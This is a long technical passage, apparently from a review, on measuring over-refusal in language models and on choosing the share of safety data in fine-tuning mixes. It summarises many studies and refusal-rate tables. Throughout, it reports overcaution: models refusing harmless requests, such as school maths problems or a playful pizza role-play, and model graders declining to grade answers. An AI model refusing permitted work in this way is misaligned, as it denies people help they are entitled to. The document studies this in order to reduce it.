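$J$ itself is also open to dispute, because the dual-use requests describe legitimate research and it isn't obvious that a good model should refuse all of them. Weidener and colleagues calculated a second version, replacing the dual-use requests with 15 that plainly deserve a refusal. Gemini's score rose from 0.13 to 0.92, which suggests that it recognises openly dangerous requests well but is permissive with dual-use research. Kimi's score was still only 0.09, so the finding that it refuses indiscriminately holds for both sets of requests.

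### String matching and model graders

String matching, the method of counting refusals that takes the least computation, searches answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Another language model can instead read each answer and label it. Röttger and colleagues compared both methods with human labels. For Llama 2 with its original instructions, people labeled 38% of answers to the safe prompts as full refusals and 22% as partial refusals. String matching, which can't separate the two, counted 48% as refusals. GPT-4 labeled 30% as full refusals and 6% as partial, so it missed most of the partial refusals. Both methods still correctly identified the most and least cautious models.

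String matching has since become less reliable. Cui and colleagues found that it differed from GPT-4's labels by only 1.2 to 2.4 points on two 2024 models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from ten public tests to six current models and found much larger errors. GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers, so string matching gave it a refusal rate of 32.8%, against 20.9% from model graders. Claude Opus 5 words its refusals more conversationally, and string matching gave it 7.0%, against 11.5% from the graders. The gap between the two models was therefore 26 points by string matching but 9 by the graders.

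This kind of error is a particular problem when comparing data mixes, because safety data teaches a model how to word its refusals as well as when to refuse. If one mix teaches apologetic refusals and another teaches refusals that begin with an explanation, string matching will count fewer refusals from the second model even if both models decline the same prompts.

String matching can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) tested a small Brazilian Portuguese model on 218 harmful prompts, and string matching classified six answers as non-refusals. When they read the six, they found only one real safety failure, while four were refusals in unexpected words. The harmful answer rate was therefore 0.5%, not 2.8%.

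Model graders sometimes refuse to grade. GPT-4 refused to classify 11 of the most harmful answers in the XSTest experiment. Menezes and colleagues found that Claude, as their grader, never gave a score for two of the six safety questions in a general quality test, whichever model had answered. The software left both questions out of the average without a warning, and eight of the project's earlier result files had the same gap. Menezes and colleagues also cite a study in which changing the grader's instructions moved the measured rate of harmful answers by up to 24 points.

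Model graders are still the better choice for most comparisons, as long as the grader and its instructions stay the same for every mix. The developer should count ungraded answers separately and read a sample of answers from each mix, including every answer that appears harmful if there are only a few.

### Refusal rates of leading models

Jordan's results from August 2026 can be used to compare six models on all four tests. An answer counts as a refusal only if two graders from other companies agree that it is one, and partial answers don't count as refusals.

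| Model | XSTest (250 harmless prompts) | CoCoNot (149) | OR-Bench-Hard (1,319) | FalseReject (1,187) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 0% | 7.0% | 15.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 0% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 0% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 0% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 1.3% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 0.7% | 32.8% | 45.2% |

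These models' refusal rates on XSTest and CoCoNot are so close to zero that the tests can hardly distinguish between them. On FalseReject, the same models refuse 15% to 45% of prompts. Neither XSTest nor FalseReject gives the true over-refusal rate, because XSTest's prompts are easy and at least one model had refused each FalseReject prompt before it was added to the test.

XSTest remains useful for smaller models that have just been through safety training. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on 16,000 ordinary and 4,000 safety prompts. After SFT, the models refused 36% to 62% of the safe XSTest prompts, as measured by string matching. A developer should choose a test on which their model scores well away from both 0% and 100%, so that a change in the mix can move the score in either direction.

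The table covers only refusals that the model itself wrote. Some companies also run a separate classifier, a program that checks a request and can block it before the model answers. On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%, so a user would be refused on 23.6% of the prompts. Opus 5 itself refuses the fewest prompts of the six models on this test, but with the classifier included, its refusal rate is higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

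A classifier also distorts results on harmful prompts. In HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the classifier blocked 34.6% of the prompts before Opus 5 could answer them, and nobody knows how the model would have responded. Opus 5 refused another 59.7%, so that rate isn't directly comparable to Haiku 4.5's 98.4%.

No data mix can change what a separate classifier blocks. This complicates *RefusalBench* too. Of the refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% carried the same reason, safety policy, and Weidener and colleagues interpret the results as a property of the company's whole service, not just the trained models. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes an even clearer case, in which the two products are the same model but only Fable has added classifiers. To measure the effect of training, a developer has to switch these classifiers off or record their blocks separately, as Jordan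 did.

Companies' own figures need the same care. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates on benign requests of any recent model, and that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have very low rates on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. But according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI recorded refusals from Fable 5 on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that about 8% of its tasks went to the older Opus 4.8, which answers when Fable's filters intervene. Anthropic's early usage data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed no such fallback in more than 95% of sessions. All of these figures can be correct because most users seldom ask about biology or computer security, so a biologist would learn little from the average about how often Fable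 5 will refuse their questions.

### Sampling error

With $n$ prompts and a true refusal rate $p$, the measured rate has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The measured rate falls within two standard errors of the true one about 95% of the time. This range can be wide. In Nguyen and colleagues' results on the 250 safe XSTest prompts, a measured rate of 34.4% had a 95% interval from 28.8% to 40.0%.

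Suppose a model trained on one mix refuses 4% of 250 prompts and a model trained on another refuses 8%, a difference of 10 answers. The standard errors are 1.2 and 1.7 percentage points, which combine to 2.1 points for the difference ($\sqrt{1.24^2+1.72^2}$). The 4-point gap is therefore 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size would need about 550 prompts.

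This calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent, although both models answered the same prompts. A paired test, such as McNemar's, uses only the prompts on which the models differ. If the second model refuses the same 10 prompts as the first and 10 more, all 10 differences are in the same direction, and chance alone would produce a result this lopsided only 0.2% of the time. If the models refuse completely different prompts, the differences split 20 to 10, which chance would produce about 10% of the time. Developers should therefore keep the individual answers as well as the rates. In a comparison by Menezes and colleagues, two models each refused 17 of 184 harmless prompts, but they had no refused prompts in common.

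Asking each question several times is a poor substitute for asking more questions, because repeats mostly confirm what the first answer showed. Jordan took the harmless prompts that each model had refused once and sent them four more times. When the graders agreed, only 2% to 15% of the prompts, depending on the model, got both refusals and answers.

Small tests are a particular problem in experiments on data mixes, where every ratio requires a separate training run and researchers save effort on the evaluation. Menezes and colleagues trained their 1.7-billion-parameter model six times, keeping the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers while raising the share of general data from 10% to 60% of the mix. They tested each version on 16 harmful and 34 harmless prompts. The table gives counts for four of the six runs, with the safety share calculated from the refusals alone.

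| General data | Safety share | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 16 of 16 | 11 of 34 |
| 40% | 51% | 15 of 16 | 3 of 34 |
| 50% | 42% | 14 of 16 | 2 of 34 |
| 60% | 34% | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 |

Over-refusal fell from 32% to 6% as general data rose from 10% to 50%, a drop of nearly three standard errors that is probably real. The evidence for the rest of the pattern is much weaker. The apparent rise in over-refusal at 60% is a difference of two answers. The apparent loss of safety at 50% is also two answers, since each of the 16 harmful prompts is worth 6.25 points. Even if a model refuses all 16, its true refusal rate could be as low as 81%. Menezes and colleagues recommend 40% general data but call the result exploratory, and they say each ratio needs 150 to 300 prompts per category.

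They tested their final model, whose mix held 48% general data, on more prompts. It refused 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts (95% interval 94.1% to 98.7%) and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones (5.8% to 14.3%). The interval for harmful prompts is less than 5 points wide, compared with about 27 points for a score of 15 out of 16. The scan also had only one training run per ratio, and a second run on the same data might have given a somewhat different model. Testing on more prompts would not have removed that doubt.

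## How much safety data to use in supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning is usually the first stage at which a developer has to choose how much safety data to use. Published experiments suggest where to start, but the best amount depends on the model, the data and the training settings, so the developer has to try several amounts.

### Running a ratio scan

A ratio scan is a set of training runs that differ only in the amount of safety data. The developer keeps the starting model, the helpful examples, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data the same in every run. Holding the helpful data fixed is usually the best of the three ways to vary the ratio in a scan.

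The amount of safety data should roughly double from one run to the next, since the first few hundred safety examples tend to change a model far more than the next few hundred. With 20,000 helpful examples, a developer might add 0, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 safety examples, which gives safety shares from 0% to 29%. Each larger set should contain the smaller ones. Otherwise, the run with 1,000 examples may do better than the run with 500 only because its examples happened to be better. The run with no safety data matters because some starting models already refuse many harmful requests, and some already over-refuse.

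The developer trains a separate model for each amount, always from the same starting point, and tests it on harmful, borderline and ordinary prompts. The developer then plots each model's rate of harmful answers against its rate of over-refusal. Suppose 1,000 safety examples give a harmful answer rate of 4% and an over-refusal rate of 12%, while 4,000 give 3% and 25%. The extra 3,000 examples prevent one more harmful answer per 100 harmful prompts but cause 13 more refusals per 100 borderline prompts, a trade few developers would accept. If the best amount seems to lie between two of those tested, it is worth training another model on an amount between them.

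The developer then needs to repeat the runs for two or three promising amounts, using new random seeds to change the order of the data and, if possible, the sample of safety examples. Suppose three runs with 1,000 examples over-refuse on 9%, 12% and 15% of prompts, and a single run with 2,000 over-refuses on 16%. The single run is 4 points above the average of the other three, but those three differ by up to 6 points, so the developer can't yet say that 2,000 is worse. The chosen model also needs a final test on new prompts, because the best of seven models on one set of prompts probably did slightly better on that set by chance.

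### The early scans

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested different amounts of safety data on three models, Meta's LLaMA 7B and 13B and Falcon 7B. They added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Each safety example paired a harmful request with a safe answer. The requests came from people who had tried to provoke harmful answers from an Anthropic model, and GPT-3.5 wrote the safe answers, most of which were refusals. All the runs trained low-rank updates, not the full weights, and the three models gave similar results.

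LLaMA 7B fine-tuned without safety data gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions. Adding 100 safety examples (0.5% of the mix) lowered the average harmfulness score, and adding 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8%) lowered it substantially. General ability hardly changed. Accuracy on a test of yes-or-no questions was 77.2% with no safety data and 77.1% with 2,000 safety examples.

Adding safety data also led to over-refusal. With 2,000 safety examples, or 9.1% of the fine-tuning data, the model over-refused on more than half of 50 borderline prompts from an early version of XSTest. A measured rate of 50% on 50 prompts has a 95% interval from about 36% to 64%, so the results show that over-refusal became severe, but not how many safety examples it took. Bianchi and colleagues did not test more than 2,000 safety examples.

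Meta ran a much larger scan in 2023 while developing Llama 2. It held about 900,000 helpful examples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. These percentages are portions of the available safety data, so "100%" means a safety share of 10% and "1%" a share of about 0.1%. Meta counted the scan as part of its RLHF work but trained each model with its usual SFT procedure.

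Reward models scored the answers. As the amount of safety data increased, the average safety score rose and the very unsafe answers gradually disappeared, while average helpfulness stayed flat. Meta attributed the flat helpfulness to the model already having plenty of helpful data. Over-refusal rose on both of Meta's tests. On ordinary helpfulness prompts, it rose from 0.006% to 0.05% (from one refusal to eight). On 210 borderline prompts, it rose from 15% to 27%, or about three standard errors.

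The flat average also hid large changes in individual answers. In one prompt, the user asked the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and then invited her out for a slice after work. The model trained on half of the safety data played along, but the model trained on all of it declined, on the grounds that strong opinions about pizza were inappropriate in a professional setting. The helpfulness score for this prompt fell from 0.81 to 0.04.

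### Safety mixes for Llama 3

For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta compared many mixes of safety and helpfulness data at two model sizes. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to reach similar safety. The larger model also achieved better combinations of the two error rates because it was better at telling borderline prompts from harmful ones. This fits the flat curves that Bai and colleagues found for large reward models, although Meta tested trained assistants rather than reward models. Meta used internal tests and reported which model needed more safety data but not the shares, so others can't reproduce the mixes.

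Meta therefore used different safety mixes for different model sizes in both SFT and DPO. Both stages combined harmful prompts, borderline prompts and ordinary helpful data. In SFT, Meta raised the ratio of borderline prompts for the more difficult kinds of risk. For DPO, it found that the model learned to tell better answers from worse ones most effectively when the two answers in a pair were very different. It also concluded from its experiments that the quality of the safety data mattered more than the quantity.

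### Newer scans on small models

In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Alpaca's 52,000 ordinary instructions. They then trained versions of it on safety data alone, using 600 to 1,800 examples, and tested each version on 2,000 harmful prompts and 500 borderline ones.

| Safety examples | Harmful answer rate | Over-refusal rate |
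|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.75% | 11.4% |
| 800 | 1.85% | 11.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.00% | 13.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.85% | 12.0% |
| 1,400 | 0.80% | 12.2% |
| 1,600 | 0.70% | 12.4% |
| 1,800 | 0.70% | 12.2% |

The number of harmful answers fell from 55 to 20 between 600 and 1,000 examples, but only from 20 to 14 between 1,000 and 1,800. The second drop is about one standard error and could easily be chance. The over-refusal rates differ by at most eight answers and show no trend. Li and colleagues chose 1,200 examples, but these figures support 1,000 about as well.

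The scan did not include a run without safety data, so it can't show whether 1,800 safety examples cause more over-refusal than none. In their main experiment, Li and colleagues trained the same model on 2,400 random examples from the same source. It refused an average of 52% of harmless prompts across five public tests, including 56% on XSTest. That run used twice as many examples as the 1,200-example run, different test prompts, and a learning rate ten times as high. The low over-refusal in the scan may depend on its much lower learning rate.

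Mou and colleagues saw 12,000 general examples weaken the effect of 4,000 safety examples in Qwen2.5-7B. The same effect appeared in three other models. Each cell below gives the harmful answer rate on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, followed by a score out of 10 for the quality of ordinary conversation.

| Model | Before training | Safety data only | With general data | Low-rank, safety data only |
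|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3%, 7.4 | 0.1%, 6.1 | 15.3%, 7.1 | 0.5%, 7.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.7%, 6.6 | 0.0%, 3.1 | 29.4%, 5.8 | 7.2%, 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 29.6%, 8.2 | 0.1%, 7.1 | 14.5%, 7.2 | 6.1%, 8.0 |

Adding general data to the Llama 3.1 mix restored most of the model's conversational quality but undid most of the safety gain on this test. It reduced safety much less on two other sets of harmful prompts, where the rate of harmful answers fell from 11% and 25% before training to about 3% with the diluted mix. A developer who tested only on easier prompts would therefore underestimate how much the general data reduced safety.

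Low-rank updates on safety data alone look better than the mix in every row and need no general data, but over-refusal still needs to be measured. Mou and colleagues did not test borderline prompts, although they noticed when reading the answers that the models fully trained on safety data alone often refused harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues also used low-rank updates, and their model still over-refused heavily.

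### Reasoning models

Ordinary refusal training can damage a reasoning model's ability to work through a problem at length before answering. *SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this by training on very little text. The model learns to begin its reasoning on harmful prompts with a fixed eight-token phrase, "Let's think about safety first". The training loss covers only those eight tokens, which leaves the model free to continue reasoning as before.

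They applied the method to two small models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps on harmful prompts alone, and the 8-billion-parameter model for 20 steps on a balanced mix of harmful prompts and mathematics problems. Each run took less than five minutes.

| Model and training | Harmfulness score | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
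|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 49.2 | 94.8% | 46.7% |
| 7B, ordinary refusals | 26.0 | 85.0% | 26.7% |
| 7B, SAFEPATH | 10.4 | 94.4% | 46.7% |
| 8B, before training | 37.3 | 90.4% | 53.3% |
| 8B, ordinary refusals | 20.8 | 86.6% | 36.7% |
| 8B, SAFEPATH | 0.0 | 84.0% | 50.0% |

SAFEPATH reduced harmful answers more than ordinary refusals did, and it largely preserved performance on the hardest math problems, from the AIME competition. That test has only 30 problems, so the 8B model's 3.3-point loss amounts to one problem. On MATH500, a broader test, the 8B model lost more points with SAFEPATH than with ordinary refusals.

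The 7B model kept its score on MATH500 without any mathematics data, while the 8B model lost 6.4 points when half of its mix was mathematics. The runs also differed in model, length and safety share, so the comparison doesn't show that the mathematics data did harm. The safety share here is also far smaller when counted by tokens than by examples. If the mathematics solutions averaged 4,000 tokens, a mix with equal numbers of safety and mathematics examples would be only 0.2% safety data by tokens.

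Some of the training carried over to harmless prompts. The 8B model wrote the safety phrase an average of 0.22 times per mathematics problem, compared with 1.71 times per openly harmful prompt. This suggests that the model doesn't fully distinguish between the two kinds of prompt, although writing the phrase is not a refusal, since the model can still go on to solve the problem.

STAR-1, a 2025 dataset, takes a more conventional approach, with 1,000 safety examples whose reasoning refers to written safety policies. According to Li and colleagues, these were the examples that GPT-4o scored highest. It is hard to compare the amount of safety data in a thousand complete reasoning examples with that in a few minutes of training on one short phrase, because the two kinds of example teach quite different things.

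### Safety share or number of examples

Bianchi et al. and Meta both increased the number of safety examples and the share of safety data in the mixture at the same time, so their experiments can't separate the two effects. Other experiments hold either the number or the share fixed.

Mou and colleagues found that models became less safe as more general data was mixed with the same 4,000 safety examples, so safety doesn't depend only on the number of safety examples. The proportion of safety data may also explain another of their findings. When they combined the safety data with general data from three sources, LIMA, a small set of carefully written examples, gave the largest gain in safety and the largest loss of general ability. But LIMA has only 1,030 examples, and they used 10,000 from each of the other sources. Safety data therefore made up about 80% of the mixture with LIMA and 29%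 with the others, which could produce the same pattern whatever the general examples contained.

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, built mixes that also help to separate the share of safety data from the number of safety examples. They trained Cohere's Aya 23 8B model in six languages. Their safety-only set held 5,457 examples, and a mix with a nominal safety share of 15% held exactly 30,000 more, or 35,457. The mix therefore almost certainly contained the whole safety set plus 30,000 general examples.

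SFT on the 15% mix cut the harmful answer rate from 31.3% to 13.6%, and on ordinary questions a GPT-4 judge preferred the new model's answers 67% of the time. Replacing the better answer to each prompt with a random choice between the better and the worse one raised the harmful answer rate by 7.4 points in the 15% mix and by 12.2 points in the safety-only set. Although the safety prompts were the same in both, poor answers did more damage when there was no general data to dilute them.

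Li and colleagues also held the share of safety data at 100% and varied the number of examples. More examples helped only up to about 1,000. Training on the full set of 19,000 examples instead of the 2,400 drawn from it at random, about eight times as much data, made a modest difference at most. On Llama 3.1 8B, the full set lowered the average harmful answer rate from 2.3% to 2.0% and over-refusal from 52% to 49%. On Qwen3.5 9B, it lowered harmful answers from 5.1% to 2.8% but raised over-refusal from 35% to 40%.

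In these small models, the number of safety examples seems to matter most below about 1,000, and their share of the training data seems to matter more above that. The number likely matters because it limits how many kinds of harm the model sees and, in a short run, how much training can change the model. The share likely matters because it sets the balance between safety and helpfulness in the average training step, which determines the balance the model reaches in a longer run.

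A comparison with Llama 2 supports the idea that the share of safety data matters more in a long training run, but only weakly, because it relies on a single prompt. About 1,000 safety examples were enough for Bianchi and colleagues, at a share of 4.8%, and for Li and colleagues, at 100%. That number does not seem to have been enough among Meta's 900,000 helpful examples. Given one of Meta's sample prompts, a request for spicy jokes for a comedy roast, the model still supplied them after training on 10,000 safety examples but opened with a refusal after 25,000. Those 25,000 examples were a share of 2.7%, close to the 2.4% at which Bianchi and colleagues saw a large effect with only 500 examples.

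A developer can use one extra run to check whether the number of safety examples or their share of the mix matters more. Suppose the scan already includes runs with 1,000 and 2,000 safety examples, each mixed with 20,000 helpful ones, so the safety shares are 4.8% and 9.1%. The extra run mixes 1,000 safety examples with 10,000 helpful ones, which raises the share to 9.1% without adding safety examples. If its error rates are close to those of the run with 2,000 safety examples, the share matters more in this setting, and the developer should add safety data whenever the helpful set grows. If they are close to those of the original run with 1,000, the existing safety data may be enough for a larger helpful set.

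### Why no single percentage carries over

In the two early scans, the mixes with the most safety data had almost the same safety share, 9% for Bianchi and colleagues and 10% for Meta. Over-refusal on borderline prompts was above 50% for Bianchi and colleagues and 27% for Meta. Different test prompts may explain part of the gap, but the starting models, data and training settings also differed, and each can change the over-refusal rate even when the safety share is fixed.

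Different starting models respond differently to the same data. After training on the same 2,400 random examples with the same settings, Qwen3.5 9B refused far fewer borderline prompts than Llama 3.1 8B but gave about twice as many harmful answers. The filtering of pretraining data may also matter. Meta observed that models needed fewer safety examples when it had left more toxic text in that data, perhaps because such models already recognise more kinds of harm.

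The content of the safety data can matter more than its amount. When Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 2,400 random examples from WildJailbreak, which also includes harmless prompts, the average harmful answer rate was 18%, compared with 2% for their usual source. In another test, they chose 1,200 examples to activate as many safety-related features inside a language model as possible, relative to the length of each prompt. The average harmful answer rate was 8.9%, compared with 13.1% for 1,200 random examples from the same dataset.

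The phrasing of requests in the safety data also has an effect. Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained on harmful requests phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") obeyed harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") more often than models trained on requests phrased as instructions. The kind of harm matters as well. Aakanksha and colleagues trained models with SFT and then DPO, and tested them on prompts about universally recognised harms. The model gave harmful answers to 8.0% of these prompts when its safety data covered harms specific to one culture, and to 12.9% when the data covered both kinds of harm.

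The helpful data may contain safety examples that nobody has counted. Bianchi and colleagues tested Guanaco, a model trained on a public set of conversations with no separate safety data. It gave unsafe answers to 24 of 50 malicious instructions, compared with 44 for the model trained on Alpaca alone, which suggests the conversations already included some refusals. A developer who adds a 5% safety share to such a set is training on more than 5% safety data. Searching the helpful set for refusals before the scan gives a better estimate of the actual share.

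Whether a model meets a target such as "under 15% harmful answers" also depends on who judges the answers. Aakanksha and colleagues had both GPT-4 and human annotators judge a sample of answers from their model trained with SFT and then DPO. GPT-4 judged 14% of the answers harmful, while the humans judged 31% harmful. Both ranked the four models tested in the same order, so a developer could rely on GPT-4 to compare mixes, but not to decide when the model has had enough safety data.

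Adding borderline prompts with helpful answers can be a better way to reduce over-refusal than changing the amount of safety data. When Li and colleagues added 1,200 such examples to their 1,200 safety examples, over-refusal on their own test fell from 12.0% to 1.4%, while harmful answers rose only from 0.85% to 1.10%. No amount of safety data they tested came close to that combination.

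## Adding harmless prompts that look harmful

Safety data often consists only of harmful prompts and refusals. Harmful intent and harmful-sounding words nearly always occur together in such data, so a model can fit it by refusing anything that sounds dangerous. Training on borderline prompts with helpful answers penalises refusing prompts just for how they sound, which is probably why adding 1,200 of them reduced over-refusal so sharply for Li and colleagues.

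If the mix contains no harmless prompts, the model quickly learns to refuse them too. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) trained five models on refusals alone. Three refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within 10 training steps, and the other two did so within 30. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B only to refuse requests for political manipulation. Its refusal rate on the safe XSTest prompts, most of which have nothing to do with politics, rose from 2% to 74%.

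### How harmless wording comes to trigger refusals

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, studied the harmless parts of harmful prompts, which they call refusal triggers. One of their examples asks for help with a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as genuine customers. Making a video and the phrase "Can you help me" are both harmless, but training the model to refuse the whole request also makes it more likely to refuse other prompts with these parts.

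GPT-4o first removed only the harmful content from each training prompt. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open one legally. GPT-4o then rewrote each result in three versions, each less similar to the original than the last. The first version kept every object and event, the second could drop one, and the third could drop several.

They tested these prompts on a version of Llama 3 8B without its original safety training. Before the experiment, it refused 2% to 4% of the prompts at every distance. After they fine-tuned it with a loss weight of 0.2 on refusals and 0.8 on helpful data, it refused 71% of the original triggers, 71% of the first rewrites, 64% of the second and 45% of the third. With no weight on helpful data, it refused at least 96% at every distance.

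The falling rates fit the explanation, but the rewrites least like the training prompts also sound less suspicious, so similarity may not be the only cause. *EVOREFUSE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) changed individual words instead. Llama 3.1 8B refused to give a recipe for a "dangerous" cake that could "explode" with flavour, but complied when those words were changed to "bold" and "burst".

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, traced over-refusal to harmful and borderline prompts producing similar gradients, much as Chen and colleagues did. They also found that this similarity stayed high throughout SFT, so ordinary training on refusals did not weaken it.

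### Matching harmless prompts to the harmful ones

As a remedy, Xue and colleagues add the refusal triggers to the training mix, paired with helpful answers. They compared 248 of these matched prompts with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, using the same harmful prompts and refusals in both runs. The table gives the results for the Llama 3 model.

| Test | Before training | Refusals and Alpaca | Refusals and matched prompts |
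|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests refused (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School mathematics problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| OR-Bench-Hard prompts refused | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Harmful answers (SorryBench) | 86% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched prompts prevented many needless refusals, though the model still refused far more than before training and gave more harmful answers than with Alpaca. The size of the advantage is doubtful, partly because all of these figures come from string matching. Bianchi and colleagues also mixed Alpaca with refusals and saw almost no loss of general ability, so a model that refuses 96% of school mathematics problems after training on thousands of ordinary instructions was probably badly tuned.

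A second comparison gives better evidence that closeness matters. When Xue and colleagues trained on the second or third rewrites instead of the original triggers, refusals of ordinary Koala requests rose from 21% to 55% and 60%, respectively, while harmful answers on SorryBench fell from 8.0% to about 4%. Harmless prompts therefore seem to prevent more refusals when they closely resemble the harmful ones, but they also prevent some refusals the developer wants.

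A few borderline prompts may have little effect in a large mix. Lu and colleagues added the 250 safe XSTest prompts, 1.2% of the final data, to 20,000 Alpaca instructions and 1,000 refusals. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on those same prompts fell only from 34% to 26%. Its rate on OR-Bench-Hard fell from 66% to 47%, but Llama 3 8B's stayed at 41%.

The same 250 prompts had more effect when Lu and colleagues used them in a separate stage before SFT, which trained the model to represent harmful and borderline prompts differently in its middle layers. After the usual SFT, Qwen2.5-7B refused 7% of the XSTest prompts and 29% of OR-Bench-Hard, with almost no loss of safety. However, a model grader preferred its answers to those of the ordinary SFT model only 46% of the time, so the extra stage may have made the answers slightly worse.

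### A controlled test of mixing

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) ran the cleanest test of borderline data in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They kept the harmful prompts, their answers and their order the same with and without the borderline data. They started with 5,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak that disguise their purpose. Llama 3 8B answered each prompt 64 times, and three safety classifiers voted on whether each answer was harmful. The researchers used the share of harmful answers to measure how hard a prompt was for this model.

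They kept the 2,388 prompts that drew harmful answers sometimes but not always. Each one exposed a weakness, and a safe answer the model had written to it served as the training target. One run trained on the hardest half (1,194 prompts) and another on a random half. A control run used the same number of ordinary harmless prompts to measure the effect of fine-tuning alone.

Two mixed runs alternated each harmful prompt with a harmless WildJailbreak prompt styled like a disguised harmful request. Each harmless prompt was paired with a helpful answer from the model. Gupta and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on Llama 3.2 3B, where half the pool was 1,244 prompts. In the table, "harmful" is the harmful answer rate on WildJailbreak, "disguised" is the refusal rate on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts in that style, and "ordinary" is the refusal rate on plain harmless prompts.

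| Training data | 8B harmful | 8B disguised | 8B ordinary | 3B harmful | 3B disguised | 3B ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary prompts (control) | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% | 11.8% | 17.6% | 4.1% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% |
| Hardest half, mixed 1:1 | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
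| Random half, mixed 1:1 | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

Training the 8B model on hard prompts alone nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the model then refused most harmless prompts that looked like disguised requests and a third of ordinary ones. Results were similar on a second set of disguised-looking harmless prompts, from WildGuardMix, where the refusal rate rose from 20% to 80% and fell back to 51% with the mix. The control run raised refusals of disguised-looking prompts by only 10 points at 8B and 3 points at 3B, so fine-tuning in general does not explain the jump.

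Mixing in harmless prompts undid about half of the rise in the 8B model and a third in the 3B model, but it increased harmful answers by 2 to 3 points. Even the better of the two 3B models trained with these prompts still refused more than half of the disguised-looking prompts. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models have less capacity to distinguish harmless prompts from harmful ones, but they tested only two sizes, both from the Llama 3 family.

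In the mixed 8B runs, choosing the hardest half of the prompts instead of a random half lowered the rate of harmful answers by 2.8 points but raised refusals of disguised-looking prompts by 19 points. In the 3B runs, harmful answers fell by 3.4 points and refusals rose by 13.8 points. Without borderline data, the choice of prompts made little difference because both halves brought harmful answers close to zero.

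The experiment lacks a run that mixes the hard prompts 1:1 with ordinary harmless prompts. Adding any helpful data at that ratio would have lowered the safety share from 100% to 50%, and the earlier experiments suggest that this alone reduces both safety and over-refusal. The results therefore show that the mixture leads to less over-refusal than refusals alone, but not how much of the improvement comes from the harmless prompts looking harmful.

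### Larger sets and better-sorted ones

FalseReject's training set has about 15,000 borderline prompts with long answers that separate safe readings of a request from unsafe ones. Zhang and colleagues added 1,300 of these to 12,000 general examples from Tulu 3, a broad instruction dataset, and trained five small base models on the mixture. They trained the comparison models on general data alone.

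Llama 3 8B's Useful Safety Rate rose from 57% to 99% on FalseReject's own test and from 45% to 65% on OR-Bench-Hard. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose by 34 points on the first test and 24 on the second. Neither model became less safe on four sets of harmful prompts. These gains are large for data that made up 10% of the mix, but gains on prompts from other sources will probably be closer to those on OR-Bench-Hard.

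After training on general reasoning examples, Llama 3 8B responded safely to only 17% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench. Adding 1,300 FalseReject reasoning examples to the mix raised this to 100%, which is surprising because the added prompts were all supposed to be harmless. The FalseReject answers probably taught caution because they explain which uses would be unsafe.

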